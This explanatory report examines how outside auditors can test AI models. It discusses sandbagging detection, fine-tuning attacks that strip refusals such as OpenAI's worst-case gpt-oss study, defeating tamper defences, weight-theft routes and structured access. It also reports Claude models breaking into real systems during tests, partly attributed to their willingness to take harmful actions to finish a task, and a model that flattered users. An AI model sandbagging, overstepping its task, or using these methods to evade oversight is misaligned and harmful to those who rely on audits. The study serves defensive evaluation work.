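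The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* concludes that the promising detection methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may reveal their abilities more easily than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Both sandbagging models in the study also came from the same Llama model.

Better tools may narrow these gaps but can't close all of them. Mathematicians have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours can't be found efficiently even with all of a model's weights. A clean inspection is therefore evidence that a model lacks the faults an auditor's methods can detect, but it doesn't rule out others.

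### Tampering to estimate the worst case

If testers try a thousand prompts and the worst answer is mild, they know only that the model can behave at least that badly. Engineers often handle this kind of uncertainty by planning for more stress than they expect, such as by designing a building to carry several times its normal load. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They reasoned that if fine-tuning can't bring out a dangerous ability, a clever prompt probably can't either.

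"Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities" reports tests on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose developers had tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge by various methods, including TAR and RepNoise. The tests applied five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering to each version and measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack.

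The UK AI Security Institute then supplied its own prompt attack, whose details most of the researchers did not know. This was a fairer test, since auditors worry most about attacks they haven't thought of. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 models, but the exceptions show that it gives a cautious estimate that usually holds, not a strict upper bound. The evidence is also limited because all 65 models came from the same original.

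The two kinds of test could give very different results. A version protected by circuit breakers scored 26% before any attack, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. An auditor limited to prompts might have certified that the knowledge was gone.

For a closed model, the estimate may greatly overstate the risk of ordinary misuse, because customers who can't fine-tune the model may never get close to the tampered score. The estimate is more realistic if the weights leak. Users will tamper with an open-weight model, so a test that doesn't include tampering omits the most obvious danger.

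### OpenAI's audit of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models in several years. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers first tried to make the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters, as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

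The researchers first removed refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained for greater ability in two fields.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to answer questions from public and internal collections using a web browser. The model was weakest at finding errors in laboratory protocols, so OpenAI used another of its models, o3, to insert mistakes into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. On questions about planning a biological attack, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version did better than human experts. The altered version still did worse than experts at debugging protocols.

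o3 served as the yardstick because OpenAI had judged it to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, the two were about equal on average, so the finding that gpt-oss remained behind o3 depends partly on which tests one counts.

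The cybersecurity training had little effect. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 practice challenges with access to a terminal. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a good approach. Removing refusals did not help because the model had never refused these tasks.

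The study also provides evidence on filtering. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology text from gpt-oss's pre-training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology-related sources. It did not make the same reduction for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. After both models had the same training against refusals, gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, so the reduced sources evidently still contained plenty to learn from. Because the researchers never trained gpt-oss on the removed documents, they can't say how much more an attacker might gain by putting them back.

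According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these results informed the release decision by helping to answer two questions. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the company's own training methods had not brought the model to that level. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI decided it would not, because on most tests some existing open model performed nearly as well as the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

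That comparison was unequal because the researchers altered only their own model. The rival models might have scored higher if altered the same way, which would make gpt-oss look like even less of an advance. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that if each release is compared only with the last, a series of small steps can reach a dangerous level without any single step looking large. They also tested a near-final version of the model rather than the one they released, and better data or software around the model might have revealed greater capabilities. Their conclusion applies to gpt-oss, and open models have since become much more capable.

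OpenAI did the tampering itself and says it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the work because the fine-tuning took so many resources. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) worked from an early draft, a description of the training data, transcripts from tests of an altered o4-mini, and a meeting with the researchers. It could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

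The review still improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI adopted nine, including fixes to a test that had overstated performance. METR considered five of its six urgent requests met. The sixth was for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI said it had set thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. This is a serious gap, because o3 had already passed the expert level on three of four biology tests. Without the thresholds, outsiders can't tell how close o3 or the altered gpt-oss came to High.

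METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to the confidential draft. METR had more information when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. It received the unredacted report, an internal critique, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Such access lets a reviewer check whether a company's public argument matches its private evidence, but the reviewer still has to take the company's experiments largely on trust.

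### The burden that tamper resistance puts on auditors

Much of this evidence came from fine-tuning. Auditors used it to restore hidden abilities and estimate the worst case, and developers use it to correct faults. A defence that makes fine-tuning difficult for attackers may therefore obstruct auditing and repair. The evidence for such obstruction is mostly indirect, but it is fairly strong for defences that interfere with all kinds of training.

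Tests of TAR suggest how an auditor with a standard set of attacks could mistake a model that is hard to train for one that doesn't know hazardous biology. Che and colleagues found that only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised a TAR model's score on hazardous biology by more than 10 percentage points, and their best tampering attack reached 36%. Qi and colleagues got above 60% from the released TAR model by repeating and adjusting their attacks. The two teams may not have tested the same version, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

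An auditor looking for sandbagging could easily make such an error. The UK team's most useful method was to fine-tune on one correct answer and see whether performance jumped. If a defence such as SpecDef makes the training collapse, performance won't jump, and a sandbagging model will look like one that lacks the ability. An alert auditor would notice the collapse but could only record the test as inconclusive.

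The developer could give auditors the model from before it applied the defence. This works well for SpecDef, because the protected model gives the same outputs as the original, and an auditor with both sets of weights can confirm that. What the auditor learns about the original's knowledge and hidden aims then also applies to the protected model. Beyond that comparison, the auditor would need the protected version only to check whether it resists tampering.

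The reply is weaker for TAR, which puts the model through hundreds of further rounds of training. The resulting model has different abilities and may have different faults. Someone could also add a hidden loyalty during those rounds, and an audit of the earlier version would miss it. The auditor could study the earlier version thoroughly and then look for differences between the two. Two cases give this approach some support. Hua calculated the adjustment that suppressed test recognition using the model from before its extra training, and the adjustment still worked afterwards. OpenAI also relied on a near-final version of gpt-oss. But both cases involve closely related models, and neither shows how much a model can change before an audit's findings no longer apply.

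Filtering the pre-training data causes fewer problems because it doesn't interfere with ordinary fine-tuning. The developer also has no earlier version to hand over, unless it trains a second model on unfiltered data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for research.

Repairs raise a similar problem. A developer that keeps an unprotected master copy can correct the fault there and reapply the defence. This takes seconds with SpecDef, but with TAR the developer has to repeat the whole loop and then check whether the repair survived it. People who download an open-weight model have no master copy. A hospital that finds a dangerous error in the model's medical advice would have to wait for the developer or undo the defence itself, and a defence that its engineers can undo won't stop many attackers. Independent researchers who study published weights without the developer's help face the same choice.

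The earlier version is also the one a thief would most want, so sharing it with auditors makes sense only if they can run and fine-tune it without making it easier to steal.

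## Does inspection itself make safeguards easier to strip?

Giving an auditor a full copy of a closed model raises the risk that someone will strip its safeguards, because thieves then have a second place to steal it from. Access that leaves the weights on the developer's machines probably adds much less risk, though nobody has measured how much. Inspecting an open-weight model adds little risk, because attackers can already download the weights.

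An auditor's access could lead to removal by four routes. Someone could steal the auditor's copy, learn from the audit how the safeguards work, rebuild the weights from readings of the model's internals, or misuse a fine-tuning service. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated how much different kinds of access contribute to such attacks on closed models, after consulting 39 experts. These are some of their ratings:

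| Access | Stealing the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Altering it | Bypassing its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | Not applicable | High |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Changing internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | High |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Medium | Low |
| Test results | Not applicable | Medium | Low | Medium |

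"High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Google, which has an obvious interest in the subject, supported the work. Still, the table is useful because it suggests that deeper access does not always increase every risk. Training data, for example, would help a rival build a similar model but would do little to help anyone get past the existing model's safeguards.

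### A stolen or leaked copy

Stealing a model is attractive because training it is expensive and running it is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the reported training cost of GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. A thief who has both can remove the model's refusals with little work.

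RAND identified 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. Several apply directly to audits: extra copies with weaker protection, outside vendors who hold sensitive information, and access that the organisation approved. RAND advises companies to keep all copies in a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people who can reach them. Sending copies to auditors places weights outside those systems and gives more people access.

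A simple calculation shows how the risk grows. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, each auditor with a copy has a 1% chance, and these chances are independent. With *n* auditors, the chance that at least one copy gets out is

1 − 0.95 × 0.99ⁿ

One auditor raises the total from 5% to about 6%, five raise it to 9.7%, and 20 raise it to 22%. If each auditor's chance were only 0.1%, 20 of them would raise the total to 6.9%. Auditors' care therefore matters as much as their number.

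These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate. The formula also treats each holder's risk as fixed, but a capable thief would look for the least protected copy, so one careless auditor could add more risk than 19 careful ones. An auditor's copy adds less risk if the developer is insecure. If the developer had a 40% chance of losing the weights, the first auditor would add 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.95.

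RAND defined five levels of security. Level 2 stops most professional hackers looking for easy targets, level 3 also covers criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3. Companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is an informed guess. If it is right, many developers are still working on protection against their own staff, and an auditor with approved access poses much the same problem as an employee.

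A case since RAND's work bears on the estimate. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic said the researchers did not reach its source code or model weights, according to *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). The case suggests that AI has made break-ins easier, but also that a company can lose control of its business systems without losing its models.

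The other development concerns the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes. RAND counted this as an advantage for defenders, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, argue that a thief who compresses the weights can smuggle them out of a data centre more easily. At a fixed transfer rate, shrinking the file tenfold would cut a 100-day theft to ten days.

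The best evidence for this route comes from copies that developers shared deliberately. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, and somebody soon posted the full weights on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. RAND counts this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time, and says there has arguably been one other, a model from the French company Mistral that leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

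Neither recipient was an auditor, and the original LLaMA had no refusal training to strip. But an auditor's copy could leak in the same way. There is strong evidence that shared copies sometimes leak, and almost none on how often an auditor's copy would.

### Knowledge of how a safeguard works

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures its design. Modern ciphers meet this standard by keeping only the key secret, a short string of digits that users can replace if it leaks. Anyone can study the design and look for flaws. If value safeguards worked this way, a developer could show auditors all its code and documents without helping an attacker.

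Trained refusals have no such key. In a closed model, the nearest equivalent is the weights. Many people know how refusal training works and how to undo it, but they can't use that knowledge on weights they don't have. However, weights make a poor key. They are enormous, they have to be loaded on every machine that runs the model, and replacing them means training another model. If someone steals the weights, the stolen copy keeps working even after the developer replaces the originals.

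An open-weight model has no secrets left to protect, so its safeguards have to withstand someone who knows everything about them. SpecDef doesn't, because anyone who recognizes its extra layers can multiply them back out. Ordinary refusal training doesn't either, but mostly not because of disclosure, since people can strip refusals with standard tools without knowing how the developer trained the model. Showing an auditor refusal-training code therefore gives away much less than explaining a defence like SpecDef.

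Some protections around a closed model depend on secrets. For level 2, RAND recommends adding private text before each user's prompt, and the exact threshold of a filter is also secret. An attacker who learned either from an audit report would have an advantage, but only until the developer changed it.

Legal scholar Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) treats Kerckhoffs's principle as one case of a more general problem. Disclosure can help both attackers and defenders, and the right policy depends on which side gains more. Secrecy works best when attackers get few attempts, learn little from each one and don't share what they learn, or when defenders can change their defenses between attacks. For example, a hidden pit may catch the first intruder, but it won't catch later ones who have been warned about it.

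On this account, secrecy does little to protect an open-weight model's safeguards. Attackers can make unlimited private attempts and share whatever works, and the developer can't change the copies they already have. A company running a closed model can defend its safeguards better because it can notice repeated attempts, close accounts and adjust its filters.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that the disclosure practices of computer security suit AI. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the vendor can write a patch and send it to users. Whether publishing AI research helps defenders depends partly on whether attackers would have found the information anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can devise a fix and get people to adopt it.

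Tampering is a difficult case by these criteria. When Qi and colleagues published their attacks on TAR, nobody could patch the copies that people had already downloaded. But the paper still helped defenders, because developers who read it knew not to rely on TAR for their next release, and auditors knew to distrust a model that merely looked hard to train.

Both of these arguments are about publication, whereas an audit normally discloses information to a few people under contract. The danger is that they accidentally reveal it. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's work on weights, that technical know-how is harder to contain than weights. It exists in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a casual conversation can reveal it. The researchers identified 44 ways it could leak, and the experts they consulted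 considered leaks through people highly feasible for attackers at every skill level.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues were concerned with techniques for building better models, but facts about safeguards can be just as compact. An attacker can learn a great deal from the sentence "A single direction controls refusal." Acting on it requires changing the model's activations, however, so it is of little use to someone who can only write prompts. Knowledge from an audit would therefore mostly make a stolen copy easier to exploit. SpecDef shows that such knowledge can be decisive against some defences, but no published experiment appears to compare attackers who have an auditor's documents with attackers who don't.

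### Reading activations and gradients

An auditor who works through a controlled interface never receives the model's weights, but might be able to calculate some of them from its outputs. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *d* activations by a matrix *W*, which has a row for each possible next token, to produce a score for each token. Each list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same *d* columns of *W*, however long the list is. Someone who collects more than *d* of these lists can find *d* by counting the independent patterns in them, and can then recover *W* in a scrambled form.

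Carlini and colleagues did this to real products in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), which Hurel and colleagues cite as evidence for the risk of reconstruction. For under $20, they extracted the final matrix of two older OpenAI models through the ordinary customer interface. The interface did not show complete lists of scores, so the researchers pieced the lists together from many queries. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

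Direct access to activations would make this easier and extend it to other layers. Many layers include a step of the form *y* = *Wx*, where *x* and *y* are lists of activations and *W* is a matrix of weights. An auditor who can read both *x* and *y* for enough independent inputs can solve for *W* exactly. Gradients can reveal *W* even more directly, because the gradient of one number in *y* with respect to *x* is a row of *W*. An attacker could in principle rebuild much of the model by working through the layers one at a time.

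The amount of data required limits this. A 10,000-by-10,000 matrix contains 100 million weights, and recovering it by algebra means reading at least 100 million numbers in *y*. Rebuilding a whole model this way would require about as much output as copying it, unless the attacker accepts an approximation. An auditor who takes away only the result of a test on the activations, such as a classifier's accuracy, learns almost nothing about individual weights. The risk therefore depends mainly on how much raw output leaves the developer's machines.

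The mathematics here is certain, and Carlini and colleagues showed that the attack works on a final layer. But no one has publicly rebuilt an entire leading model from its activations or gradients. A final layer alone isn't a working model, so recovering it doesn't give an attacker a model to strip of safeguards.

A more immediate concern is that gradients help people write prompts that get past the safeguards. Such prompts can do harm, but they leave the safeguards in place, and the developer can respond. Another concern is *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models by sending them many automated queries. Someone who distills a model can copy its abilities without copying its refusals. But paying customers can already send a model large numbers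 of queries, so an auditor's queries add little risk unless they return something customers don't get, such as the model's unedited reasoning.

### Fine-tuning services

Researchers have repeatedly weakened the safeguards of closed models through the fine-tuning services that developers offer, so there is good evidence that this route works. It doesn't require stealing anything.

But the resulting model is much easier to control than a stolen one because it stays on the developer's machines. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, partly because someone could alter the model for all its later users. That part of the risk disappears if an auditor can change only a scratch copy.

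How much risk an audit adds also depends on what access the company already sells. If any customer can fine-tune the model, adding a careful auditor makes little difference. If the company opens fine-tuning only to auditors, or relaxes its screening for them, the audit creates a new opportunity to strip the safeguards. An outsider would most likely exploit it by obtaining an auditor's login.

### Incidents so far

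There appears to be no publicly documented case in which an auditor's access led to stolen weights or to someone removing a model's trained safeguards. In the nearest case, in April 2026, a small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability, on the day the company announced it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at another company to work out where the model was.

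Bloomberg based its account on one unnamed person, but it also saw screenshots and a live demonstration. The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for hacking. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems, and there was no report that anyone took the weights. The case shows how people can get an evaluator's access when they were never supposed to have it, but this group gained use of the model, which Anthropic could cut off.

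Anthropic had also offered Mythos to about 40 organisations so that they could secure their own systems. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, said that thousands of people at those organisations probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. The calculation above applies the same reasoning to copies instead of logins.

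A different kind of failure occurred when evaluators tested models with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had left out the cybersecurity safeguards that come with its released models, as is standard in such tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the partner's setup was connected to the internet by mistake.

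The harm in these cases came from less protected versions of models that existed for testing, not from theft or the removal of a safeguard that the developer wanted to keep. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes it to both a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. Anyone assessing the risks of an audit should therefore consider both who might steal the test version and what it might do while the auditor is using it.

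The lack of a documented theft is only weakly reassuring. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Suppose each assessment had involved a full copy of the weights, which is very unlikely. Even with a 3% chance of a leak per assessment, there would be about a 40% chance of no leaks at all (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40). Thefts can also remain secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

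### Publication and revocable access

Publishing the weights is the extreme case of sharing copies, and the developer can't undo it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models in their paper on open-weight models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so the company went back to an earlier version. If someone found a similar fault in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, the company could publish a corrected version but could not recall the original, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

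Revocable access has limits too. A developer has to notice misuse before stopping it, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the forum group still had access to Mythos about two weeks after the model's announcement. Closing an account also doesn't erase what its user has learned or saved. But it does stop further use, which a developer can't do when the model is a file on someone else's computer.

There is still a substantial case for publication, largely because it allows outside scrutiny. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, and Qi and colleagues broke TAR, without needing a developer to choose them as auditors or approve their conclusions. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 similarly allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. A company that grants access case by case might exclude its harshest critics, and would probably not think to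 invite some of the people who turn out to have the best ideas.

Open weights also spread power. People who can run a capable model themselves don't depend on a few companies to decide who may use it or for what. This mattered to Hugging Face in July 2026, when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company analysed the attack on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model. None of the attacker's data, or the credentials it contained, had to leave the company.

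Users of open weights can also confirm which model they are running by calculating a digital fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the one the developer published. Even a tiny alteration to the file would change the fingerprint. Someone who uses a closed model through a website normally has to trust that the company hasn't replaced or changed it. A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the model is safe, but it means researchers who examine the file are studying the same model that everyone else downloaded.

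A small group of approved auditors would struggle to reproduce these benefits, so the risk of stripping isn't enough to decide whether a developer should publish. That risk is a reason to test the model without its safeguards before publishing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

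## How could outsiders examine a model without receiving a copy?

Auditors can run nearly every white-box test on a closed model while its weights stay on the developer's machines. But the audit then depends on equipment the developer controls, so the auditor needs a way to verify that the results are genuine.

### How structured access developed

Debate about releasing AI models once focused on which information to publish. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use without learning enough to build or alter it. Providing this kind of access requires controls on who may use the model and for what, as well as controls that stop users from getting around those limits by modifying the model or making their own version.

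Withholding some of the information about a model is a poor substitute for structured access. Microsoft researchers who worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive text published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. People who found replacement code online had full use of the model, while others couldn't use it at all. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, which began with the smaller versions, also doesn't meet Shevlane's definition of structured access, because OpenAI couldn't control what people did with the versions it had published. GPT-3 was an early example of structured access, since customers could reach it only through OpenAI's service.

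Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, asked what access outside researchers would need to study a model without receiving a copy. They reviewed published safety research, interviewed researchers, and sorted access into five kinds: sampling a model's outputs, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and seeing background material such as training data. Researchers who evaluated models mostly needed sampling, preferably with fine-tuning, while those who studied how models work inside needed almost all five kinds.

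Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research interfaces with fine-tuning, token probabilities and stable versions of each model. They left out access to internals because it was sensitive and the methods that used it were immature. The immaturity objection is now weaker, because researchers have used tools that read activations to find hidden behaviours that conversation missed. More recent proposals include access to internals and focus on how to protect them.

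### Sending the analysis to the model

Shevlane suggested that an auditor could upload a program, which the developer would run on the model before sending back the results. Writing a program for a model one can't see is hard, so a paper on audits by Casper and colleagues describes a version in which the auditor first receives a mock model and mock data, debugs the program on them, and then submits it to run on the real ones.

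The program can read activations, compute gradients or fine-tune a temporary copy. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can tell tests from ordinary use. The program could collect activations on 2,000 prompts of both kinds and train a classifier to separate them. It would return only the classifier's accuracy, so the activations would stay on the developer's machines.

Examining a model without a copy works better for tests that an auditor can specify in advance than for exploratory work, in which each result suggests the next test. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that to study a model's internals "you'd need everything", including full access to its code. Another thought researchers could map which parts of a model produce an answer without the researchers seeing the underlying numbers. A third objected that even such a map would reveal the number and size of the model's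 components.

Information could leak through the results. A dishonest auditor could write a program that hides pieces of the weights in what look like test scores. A limit on the size of the results makes this slow. If the weights take up two terabytes and each audit can return one megabyte, copying them all would take two million audits.

Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which the developer can object to a particular request and someone rules on the objection, since some partial readings could help an auditor reconstruct the model and others would be harmless.

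The developer normally keeps the logs in this arrangement. It can also read the auditor's programs before running them, and so learn what the auditor is looking for. The main costs are building the interface and paying for the computing. Bucknall and Trager suggest running the interface separately from the commercial service if heavy security would slow customers down, and they warn that any new interface gives intruders another target.

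### Visiting the model

Auditors could instead work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues propose giving them unrestricted white-box access there, so they could read activations, compute gradients and fine-tune copies of the model, adjusting their plans as they went. They compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts from about 80 countries. Charnock and colleagues list protections that other industries use for such visits, including personnel screening, escorts, document-review rooms and a ban on wireless connections from outside devices.

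None of these methods can stop auditors from remembering what they saw. Charnock and colleagues worry that evaluators who work for several AI companies could accidentally carry know-how from one company to another. Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater danger, since rival companies regularly recruit them. But they doubt that a company could enforce its rules as firmly on visiting auditors as on its own staff without a legal requirement.

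Visits take a lot of people's time. Auditors have to travel, and the developer has to provide supervisors, who may have no experience of this work. The session logs are on the developer's machines, but an auditor in the room can at least watch the model being loaded and take notes.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call on-site work "preferred but currently unfeasible". AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may see foreign inspectors as spies or a threat to sovereignty. These obstacles mostly affect compulsory cross-border inspections, so the paper conflicts less with Casper and colleagues than it seems to. A company can still invite auditors in, and Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits in the meantime.

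### Working remotely on isolated machines

An auditor can also log in remotely to a machine that holds the model and has no other connection to the internet. The auditor can then run the same tests as on a site visit, without travelling. Tlaie and Farrell recommend separate networks, encrypted connections and a limit on how fast data can leave.

The speed limit can make the weights very slow to steal. Suppose they take up two terabytes. At one megabit per second, they would take about six months to copy. At ten kilobits per second, they would take about 50 years, or five if the thief first compressed them tenfold. The slower connection can still carry over 100 megabytes a day, which is plenty for scores and short reports. It is too slow to be a good way to export raw activations, since 10,000 of them, stored at two bytes each, would take 16 seconds. The auditor would have to analyse them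 on the isolated machine, which is also safer.

Remote work creates more opportunities for ordinary security failures. In Tlaie and Farrell's examples, an attacker tricks an evaluator into revealing a password, someone accidentally posts an access key publicly, and a badly configured test machine exposes one team's data to another. Hurel and colleagues recommend physical security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and environments that block exports, although an auditor can still photograph the screen.

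Remote work also makes it easier for both sides to hold a trustworthy log. Each entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the match with every later one. If the auditor keeps the latest fingerprint, the developer can't change old entries undetected. Tlaie and Farrell propose storing such logs on a blockchain, a record shared among many computers, but acknowledge that this may be hard to scale and integrate with existing systems. The log also won't show events that the developer's software never recorded.

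### Matching access to trust and need

Most proposals combine these arrangements in tiers, so that an outsider gets only the access that a particular job requires. Charnock and colleagues define three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the evaluator learns about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, possibly with refusals or filters removed, and read its reasoning | Its standing instructions, excluded training topics and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
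| AL2 | See token probabilities and some activations, and fine-tune on chosen data | Test methods, filter thresholds and the share of hazardous training data | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | View and change activations, compute gradients and fine-tune towards a custom goal | Full internal test reports, how the developer prepared the data, and collections of adversarial prompts | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

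These levels depend mainly on the model, whereas Bucknall and Trager base their tiers more on the researcher and reserve the most sensitive access for people who have earned the developer's trust, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement. They acknowledge that somebody would have to decide who qualifies and what counts as research. A tier based on trust could also shut out a competent critic whom the developer dislikes.

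Hurel and colleagues adopt the three labels but include full access to the weights and training data at AL3. Charnock and colleagues list activations, gradients and controlled searches of the training data at that level. They note that an interface can provide white-box tools while the weights stay on the developer's servers. "AL3 access" is therefore as ambiguous as "white-box access".

A higher access level also doesn't always mean more risk. Both papers put ordinary fine-tuning one level below full reading of a model's internals, but fine-tuning may well be safer when it is done on a temporary copy on an isolated machine.

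Deeper tiers cost more because evaluators need more time and the developer must supervise them. A long evaluation can delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results describe an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation and use standard terms to shorten negotiations. The developer usually keeps the logs at every tier, unless an outside body runs the scheme.

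### An example: do the refusals survive fine-tuning?

Suppose a developer claims that its closed model keeps refusing harmful requests even after 500 steps of harmful fine-tuning. An auditor could test this as follows:

1. The developer fixes one version of the model and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of its weights.
2. The auditor uses a mock model to prepare the training program, 300 harmful test requests and a method of scoring the answers.
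3. The developer loads a temporary copy onto an isolated machine. It turns off any screening of training examples, since the test would otherwise measure the screening.
4. The program fine-tunes the model 40 times, starting from the original weights each time. It tries eight learning rates with five random seeds each.
5. After each run, the program measures refusals and general ability on the same machine. It returns those scores and a record of how training went. The auditor reads a sample of the answers there to check the scoring.
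6. The developer deletes the tuned copies, including backups and intermediate versions, and both sides sign a record of the deletion.

Suppose the model still refuses 90% of requests after 37 of the runs, but only 5% after the other three, with its general ability intact. The average refusal rate is about 84%, but the claim is false because an attacker needs only one successful run. If those three runs had also made the model useless, the attacks would have failed, though the auditor might want to try gentler settings before accepting the claim.

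The auditor needs to be free to choose the fine-tuning settings. Casper and colleagues note that finding good ones can take weeks or months, so borrowing the developer's code saves a lot of work. But the developer's preferred settings might be the ones its defence withstands best. Qi and colleagues defeated TAR partly by lengthening the warmup, which an auditor restricted to a few standard options could not have done.

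Very little needs to leave the machine. The most sensitive results are the training examples and settings that worked, because they would help anyone who later stole the weights. Charnock and colleagues warn about this kind of leak, so the auditor should store that material as carefully as the model itself.

How much deletion matters depends on the training method. If the program trained only a small set of added weights, the resulting file is useless without the original model. If it adjusted all the weights, each tuned copy is a complete model without its safeguards, and a thief could use it immediately. The auditor can't confirm that every copy is gone, but the developer could make another at any time anyway. Deletion mainly protects against theft and accidental use of the wrong version.

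### Contracts and responsibilities

Technical controls don't determine what auditors can say or do after an audit. Casper and colleagues look to financial auditing for rules that do. Financial auditors are trained to handle confidential material, work under contracts that set the terms of each engagement, and have legal duties to avoid conflicts of interest. Tlaie and Farrell recommend similar rules but add that confidentiality must not weaken protections for whistleblowers.

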